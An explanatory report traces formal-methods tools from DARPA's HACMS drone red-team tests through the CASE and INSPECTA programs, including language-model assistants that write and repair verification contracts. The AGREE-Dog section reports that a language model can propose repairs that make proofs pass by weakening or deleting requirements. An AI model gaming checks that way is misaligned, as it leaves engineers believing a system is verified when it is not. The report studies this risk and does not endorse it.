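| 1 | New flight and communication software, much of it in Ivory | Original mission software, running in Linux on top of seL4 |
| 2 | A second computer running seL4, with the camera software confined to Linux | Some mission software in Ivory, and code generated by Trusted Build |
| 3 | A complete architecture model and geofencing, which keeps the aircraft inside a set area | Some flight-control software in Ivory, and geofencing |

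After the first phase, the red team had six weeks to attack the quadcopter wirelessly, and failed. Fisher and colleagues report that in a harder test in the second phase, the red team received administrator access to the Linux partition on both aircraft, as if it had already broken into the camera software. In another six weeks, it could not get out of the partition or disrupt either aircraft's operation. When it attacked the quadcopter from inside the partition during a flight, it destroyed the camera application, but all the functions needed for flight kept working.

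In February 2017, the Little Bird faced two attacks while flying itself near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. The first came from a compromised device in the USB port that normally held a drive for flight data. In the original design, malware could spread from the data-logging software to the camera controls and stow the camera, which would end a mission that depended on it for guidance. In the new design, the data-logging software and the camera software had separate partitions, and the malware could not leave the data-logging partition. The second attack, which started in the camera software and was meant to send the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace, also failed.

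Hackers had another chance in August 2021, when DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON security conference. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the seL4 researchers, announced that they had failed too. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, they could still break into the camera software but could not get from there to the flight controls.

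### What the red team still found

Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more critical, saying that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the program. It still praises the vehicles as resilient "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems" and reports no memory corruption or failures of isolation in the verified components tested in the last phase.

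The most serious vulnerabilities for this requirement were in communications. For nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles, the red team found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. This finding covers both ground vehicles and aircraft, and the report does not identify which vehicles had which problems. Draper Laboratory does not blame the tools, because the program had decided early on that many aspects of communications security were out of scope, and no tool was claimed to provide proven cryptographic protection. Klein and colleagues also assumed strong and correctly implemented encryption in their analysis of the quadcopter. The part of the argument about encryption, on which everything after Decrypt depends, therefore had much weaker support than the part about isolation.

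The red team had also found a replay attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. The repeated command is unmodified and originally came from the ground station. It would therefore satisfy the requirement as worded, so proving that the software met the requirement would not have stopped the attack.

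Geofencing had a similar problem. Fisher and colleagues report that researchers had proved the Little Bird's geofencing software functionally correct, but Draper Laboratory found a geofencing violation on one of the air vehicles. Draper attributes the violation to a specification that did not match what people intuitively wanted. It also warns that non-expert users may misunderstand what a tool has verified and think their system is safer than it is.

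The successful defenses are good evidence for the combined approach, but they don't show how much AGREE or Resolute contributed. The team changed the architecture, the programming language and the operating system, and the published tests compare the new aircraft with the originals, not with versions built without one of the tools. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher also credits a variety of formal methods. seL4 directly confined the red team to the Linux partition. AGREE and Resolute helped the team check the design that seL4 enforced, and a good engineer might have found a safe design without them.

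## Who has used and extended the tools since HACMS?

Collins Aerospace and its research partners have used AGREE and Resolute in two more DARPA programs since HACMS ended. Anyone can download both tools for free, but there is much less evidence of what outsiders have done with them.

### The open-source release

The HACMS team first released the tools together in a GitHub repository named after the SMACCM project. The installation instructions were to download version 2.0.8 of OSATE, unzip a folder of plug-ins into it and install the JKind model checker separately. A Clemson University course sent students to the same repository in its setup guide, so AGREE reached at least one classroom outside the original team.

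Each tool now has its own repository under Loonwerks, the GitHub account where the Collins researchers publish their software. Collins Aerospace owns Resolute and distributes it under a license similar to the three-clause BSD license, which allows modification and commercial use. AGREE has a BSD license, according to Loonwerks. In late 2024, 13 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) AGREE, and 52 had starred JKind. These counts are not evidence of a large public following, but stars are a crude measure, since a company can use a tool without anyone starring it.

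The OSATE editor is still actively maintained. Wrage (2026) announced version 2.19.0 on August 21, 2026, in *New stable release*, but AGREE may not work in it. Loonwerks' *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)* says that users must match the version of AGREE to the version of OSATE, because even minor OSATE updates may break compatibility. In OSATE's *Release Notes* (2025), the entries from June 2021 to June 2022 warn that Resolute and AGREE are "no longer integrated" and direct users to old copies from OSATE 2.3.7. In March 2023, OSATE's own assurance feature, ALISA, switched to the official Collins release of Resolute.

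### CASE: from a security requirement to generated code

The first of the two DARPA programs was Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE). It aimed to make the HACMS approach repeatable, scalable and more incremental, according to *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022). The Collins team built BriefCASE, a toolset that combines AGREE and Resolute with tools for the steps that HACMS engineers had done largely by hand.

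*Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) explains the process using a surveillance drone as an example. The drone's mission computer started with four programs: a radio, a flight planner, a waypoint manager and a serial link to the flight computer. The planner was existing Linux software.

An engineer starts with an ordinary AADL model of the system. Two analysis tools, GearCASE and DCRYPPS, search it for likely vulnerabilities and propose requirements. The engineer imports each requirement or records a reason for leaving it out. For the drone, this step led to seven new requirements, including one that command messages from the ground station be well formed. BriefCASE turns every imported requirement into a Resolute goal and marks it "undeveloped", so the assurance case has a visible gap until someone supplies evidence.

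The engineer then picks a transformation from a library, and BriefCASE changes the model. To handle badly formed messages, BriefCASE inserts a filter, a component that passes on only messages matching a specification. It then reroutes the connections through the filter and attaches an AGREE contract. Other transformations add a monitor that raises an alert, a gate that blocks messages after an alert, or an attestation component, which tests whether a remote computer is running trustworthy software. The drone received four filters, two monitors, and an attestation manager with its gate. Another transformation moved the planner, unchanged, into a Linux virtual machine on seL4.

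The new filters and monitors need code, and AGREE by itself only assumes that this code meets the contracts. A tool called SPLAT generates the code from the AGREE contract and proves that the two are equivalent. The code is in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, so the proof extends to the binary program. CakeML manages memory with a garbage collector, which can pause a program unpredictably. Cofer and colleagues had not found this to be a problem but advise caution where timing must be strict.

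AGREE checks that the contracts in the transformed model are still compatible. For example, the geofence monitor must guarantee everything the waypoint manager assumes. The team also built the computer's fixed schedule into the contracts, which makes the analysis more realistic than AGREE's default, in which all components step together. Two other tools check the model's structure. Awas traces information flow and can check that nothing from the ground station reaches the flight controls without passing through the gate and filters. Resolint checks whether the model conforms to modeling standards, much as a linter does for source code.

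HAMR then generates the seL4 configuration and the code that connects the components, as Trusted Build did in HACMS. Researchers at Kansas State University lead HAMR's development. In *Model-Driven Development for the seL4 Microkernel Using the HAMR Framework*, Belt, Robby and colleagues argue that seL4 has not reached its potential partly because application developers lacked such tools. HAMR can also target Linux and the Java virtual machine, so engineers can debug a system on a workstation before moving it to seL4. For each seL4 build, a solver proves that the configuration contains every communication path in the AADL model and no others. This improves on Trusted Build, but the proof covers only the paths between components, not everything the generated code does.

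Resolute assembles the evidence. When BriefCASE inserts a filter, it also adds a ready-made argument with four parts:

- SPLAT's proof shows that the code meets the contract.
- The filter is still in the right place in the model.
- No other path bypasses the filter.
- AGREE has verified that the filter does its job in the system.

If a later change to the design removes the filter or opens a path around it, the goal fails. Resolute also added terms from Goal Structuring Notation, so engineers can now record the assumptions, context and justification behind a claim. They can also mark a claim as solved on their own authority, so reviewers still have to look for such claims.

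### A test with helicopter engineers

Cofer and colleagues report that the hardened drone software withstood a variety of cyber-attacks, but they don't describe the attacks. Their second demonstration is more informative about the tools because Collins product engineers with no experience of formal methods did most of the work. The engineers, who maintained the avionics of the CH-47F military transport helicopter, wanted to connect wireless tablets for the pilot and soldiers without giving attackers a way in.

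The engineers modeled the avionics in AADL, ran AGREE and Resolute, and added filters, monitors, attestation and seL4. They turned an existing video-processing module into a gateway between the tablets and the rest of the aircraft. Some of the monitors look for false reports of nearby air traffic, such as reports in which an aircraft's position and speed are inconsistent. At the final demonstration in Huntsville, Alabama, in December 2021, the staged attacks included malicious code on a tablet and spoofed aircraft. The defenses were meant to measure and block the tablet's software and to tag the suspicious aircraft.

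The engineers finished on time and within budget, but the researchers helped them write AGREE contracts, and they had to write the network adapters and proxies by hand. They also underestimated the monitors' processing time at first and had to optimize the code. The seL4 proofs did not yet cover the helicopter system's processor, though the team expected only minor differences from the proofs for similar processors. The demonstration took place in a laboratory, not in flight, and had no comparison group using ordinary methods. It shows that newcomers could use the toolset with expert support, but not how much time or money the toolset saves.

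### Why more companies don't use them

The developers have described several obstacles to adoption. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) contrasts defense contractors with large technology companies, which have skilled staff, vast resources and control over their own processes. Contractors strongly need formal methods, but specialists are hard to recruit, and the tools are often fragile and a poor fit for existing workflows. *Creating Better System Models* (Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) adds that corporate IT departments tend to avoid open-source software and that the results of formal analysis are hard to understand.

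Kahn and Srinivasan work for MathWorks, which sells the engineering software MATLAB and Simulink. With three Collins engineers, they rebuilt AGREE's style of reasoning in MathWorks products that many companies already have. An engineer draws the architecture in System Composer, writes each contract as a small MATLAB class and links it to a requirement. Simulink Design Verifier does the proof. When a proof fails, the engineer sees a sequence diagram, which shows messages passing between components in order. AGREE would show a table of values instead. The team compared its case studies with equivalent AGREE models. One example is the toy system with components A, B and C, with 32-bit integers instead of AGREE's unlimited ones.

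This is the clearest case of people outside the original team adopting the method, but not the tool. Their work addresses the problems of commercial support and cryptic results. Engineers still have to write the contracts, and the new team had not yet tried more complex models. The toolbox was available from its developers on request.

Training is another obstacle, and Galois has released hands-on guides with example models for AADL and the CASE tools. To fit the tools into ordinary workflows, Collins made a command-line version of AGREE that can run whenever an engineer checks in a change to a model. It emails the engineer if verification fails. This work is part of INSPECTA, the Collins-led project in DARPA's PROVERS program, which aims to let traditional product engineers build and maintain high-assurance systems. The project's test platforms include the mission computer of a small tube-launched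 drone, and by 2025 Collins had completed an initial integration of seL4 into that family of mission software.

### AGREE-Dog: a language model that repairs contracts

*Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) describes AGREE-Dog, an assistant for engineers faced with a counterexample. According to the paper, finding and repairing the cause by hand sometimes takes days or weeks. AGREE-Dog gives a language model the AADL project, the requirements in English, the counterexample and AGREE's log. The model explains the failure in plain language and suggests a repair. If the engineer accepts the repair, AGREE checks the whole system again before the change goes into the shared repository.

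The team tested AGREE-Dog with OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.1. It prepared 13 scenarios from an AADL model of a car, with faults in the top-level controller, the steering or the transmission. Each scenario had about 400 lines of model, plus a counterexample and requirements of under 100 lines each. After the repairs, AGREE proved every contract valid, and human input made up less than 0.1% of the workflow. The developers say in one place that repair time fell to "minutes/seconds" and in another that it fell to "minutes/hours", but they don't report a timed comparison with engineers working alone. The scenarios were much smaller than the HACMS quadcopter's model.

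AGREE's second check catches repairs that leave the contracts in conflict, but not repairs that make the proof succeed by requiring less of the system. For example, if a steering guarantee fails, deleting it would remove the failure. Tahat and colleagues acknowledge that some proposed repairs violate the system requirements. AGREE-Dog gives the language model the written requirements and the log to help it avoid such repairs, but this doesn't prove that a repair meets the requirements, so the engineer has to understand what it changes before accepting it. The HACMS-era teams faced the same problem when they amended requirements themselves, but AGREE-Dog makes amendments much faster, which leaves less time to notice a bad one.

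### GUMBO takes AGREE's place in SysML v2

Many systems engineers use SysML rather than AADL, and the second version, SysML v2, is precise enough to describe much of what AADL describes. Galois, with partners including Collins and the Software Engineering Institute, has released a library that adds AADL's concepts to SysML v2. Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR* that SysML v2 has no annexes, which is a difficulty for tools like AGREE. They put contracts inside what is essentially a comment, which HAMR then reads.

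Those contracts are written in GUMBO, a language from Kansas State, not in AGREE's language. Cofer's 2024 plans for INSPECTA included compositional reasoning for SysML v2 and coupling AGREE more closely with GUMBO. Hardin (2025) lists both languages as the project's tools for that reasoning. However, the project's published SysML v2 examples use GUMBO, while AGREE-Dog's test models were in AADL. GUMBO is therefore best seen as a successor to AGREE in the SysML v2 toolchain, not a new version of AGREE.

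A GUMBO contract for an incubator's heater, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
case REQ_THERM_2:
  assume current_temp < desired_temp.lower;
  guarantee heat_control == On;
```

The main difference from AGREE is that HAMR links contracts to code, whereas AGREE's proof stops at the leaf contract. HAMR's *The GUMBO Contract Language* defines a contract in terms of one run of a thread. The system freezes the thread's inputs, the thread finishes its computation, and then the system releases the outputs. HAMR translates the contract into conditions on the thread's code. The Verus verifier checks these conditions for programs in Rust, a memory-safe language, and a similar tool, Logika, checks them for programs in Slang, a subset of Scala. HAMR can also turn the contract into tests or a monitor that runs with the finished system. The proof doesn't cover HAMR's generated infrastructure code,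 so users have to trust that code.

Proofs about whole systems came later. One example in HAMR's *GUMBO System Properties* starts with a number from -100 to 100. One component adds 1, and the next reduces anything above 100 to 100. The system property is that the result is one more than the original number, or 100 if the original was 100. Verus proves this from the components' contracts, without using their code, much as AGREE would. The engineer must also state which components run in sequence and which may run in either order. The proof then covers every schedule that satisfies those constraints, and HAMR checks that the deployed schedule is one of them.

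HAMR's developers call this feature a "usable prototype". Engineers have to add some intermediate facts by hand, and failures don't yet appear in the model editor. GUMBO also can't express timing properties or limits on information flow. The HACMS requirement that commands come only from the ground station would therefore need a separate analysis such as Resolute's.

Hatcliff and colleagues report that DornerWorks, a partner in the INSPECTA project, used HAMR to build a firewall and found a tenfold reduction in development time. The figure is DornerWorks' own, and Hatcliff and colleagues don't explain what the development time was compared with.

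### Coding agents write the contracts

INSPECTA's researchers have begun using coding agents to turn English requirements into contracts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) argue that language models make formal tools more necessary, because nobody should accept a "pile of code" that its developers don't understand. They want the agent to produce a model and contracts that people can inspect.

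The test case was the Isolette, an infant incubator from a US aviation handbook on writing requirements. OpenAI's Codex agent first worked from the requirements alone. After 33 minutes and about 19 million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), it had not completed one GUMBO block in SysML v2, and it tended to revert to AADL.

The team then gave Codex "meta-rules", reusable instructions for turning common kinds of requirement into contracts. One rule maps requirements of the form "if this condition holds, the output shall have this value" to a GUMBO case like the one above. HAMR and Logika check what Codex writes and return any errors for it to repair. With the rules, Codex produced more than 40 contracts, and the existing Slang application code passed every verification check. Tahat and colleagues report a total of 25 minutes and about 4 million tokens.

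The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The demonstrations used GPT-5.1 Max without the rules and GPT-5.2 Max with them, so a better model may explain part of the improvement. The Isolette was also both the benchmark and the first "golden example", one of the verified cases from which the team extracts rules. The abstract reports an increase in task throughput of about 58 times, while the talk's chart appears to show a rise from 0.06 to 1.67, or about 28 times.

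Fewer people now need formal-methods skills, but experts still curate the rules. Logika can confirm that the code meets a contract, but not that the contract captures the meaning of the English sentence. The seL4 Summit 2026 schedule lists a September talk by John Hatcliff of Kansas State on a broader agent framework for HAMR. The framework covers models, contracts, code and testing, and sets points where people validate the properties and audit the agents' work.
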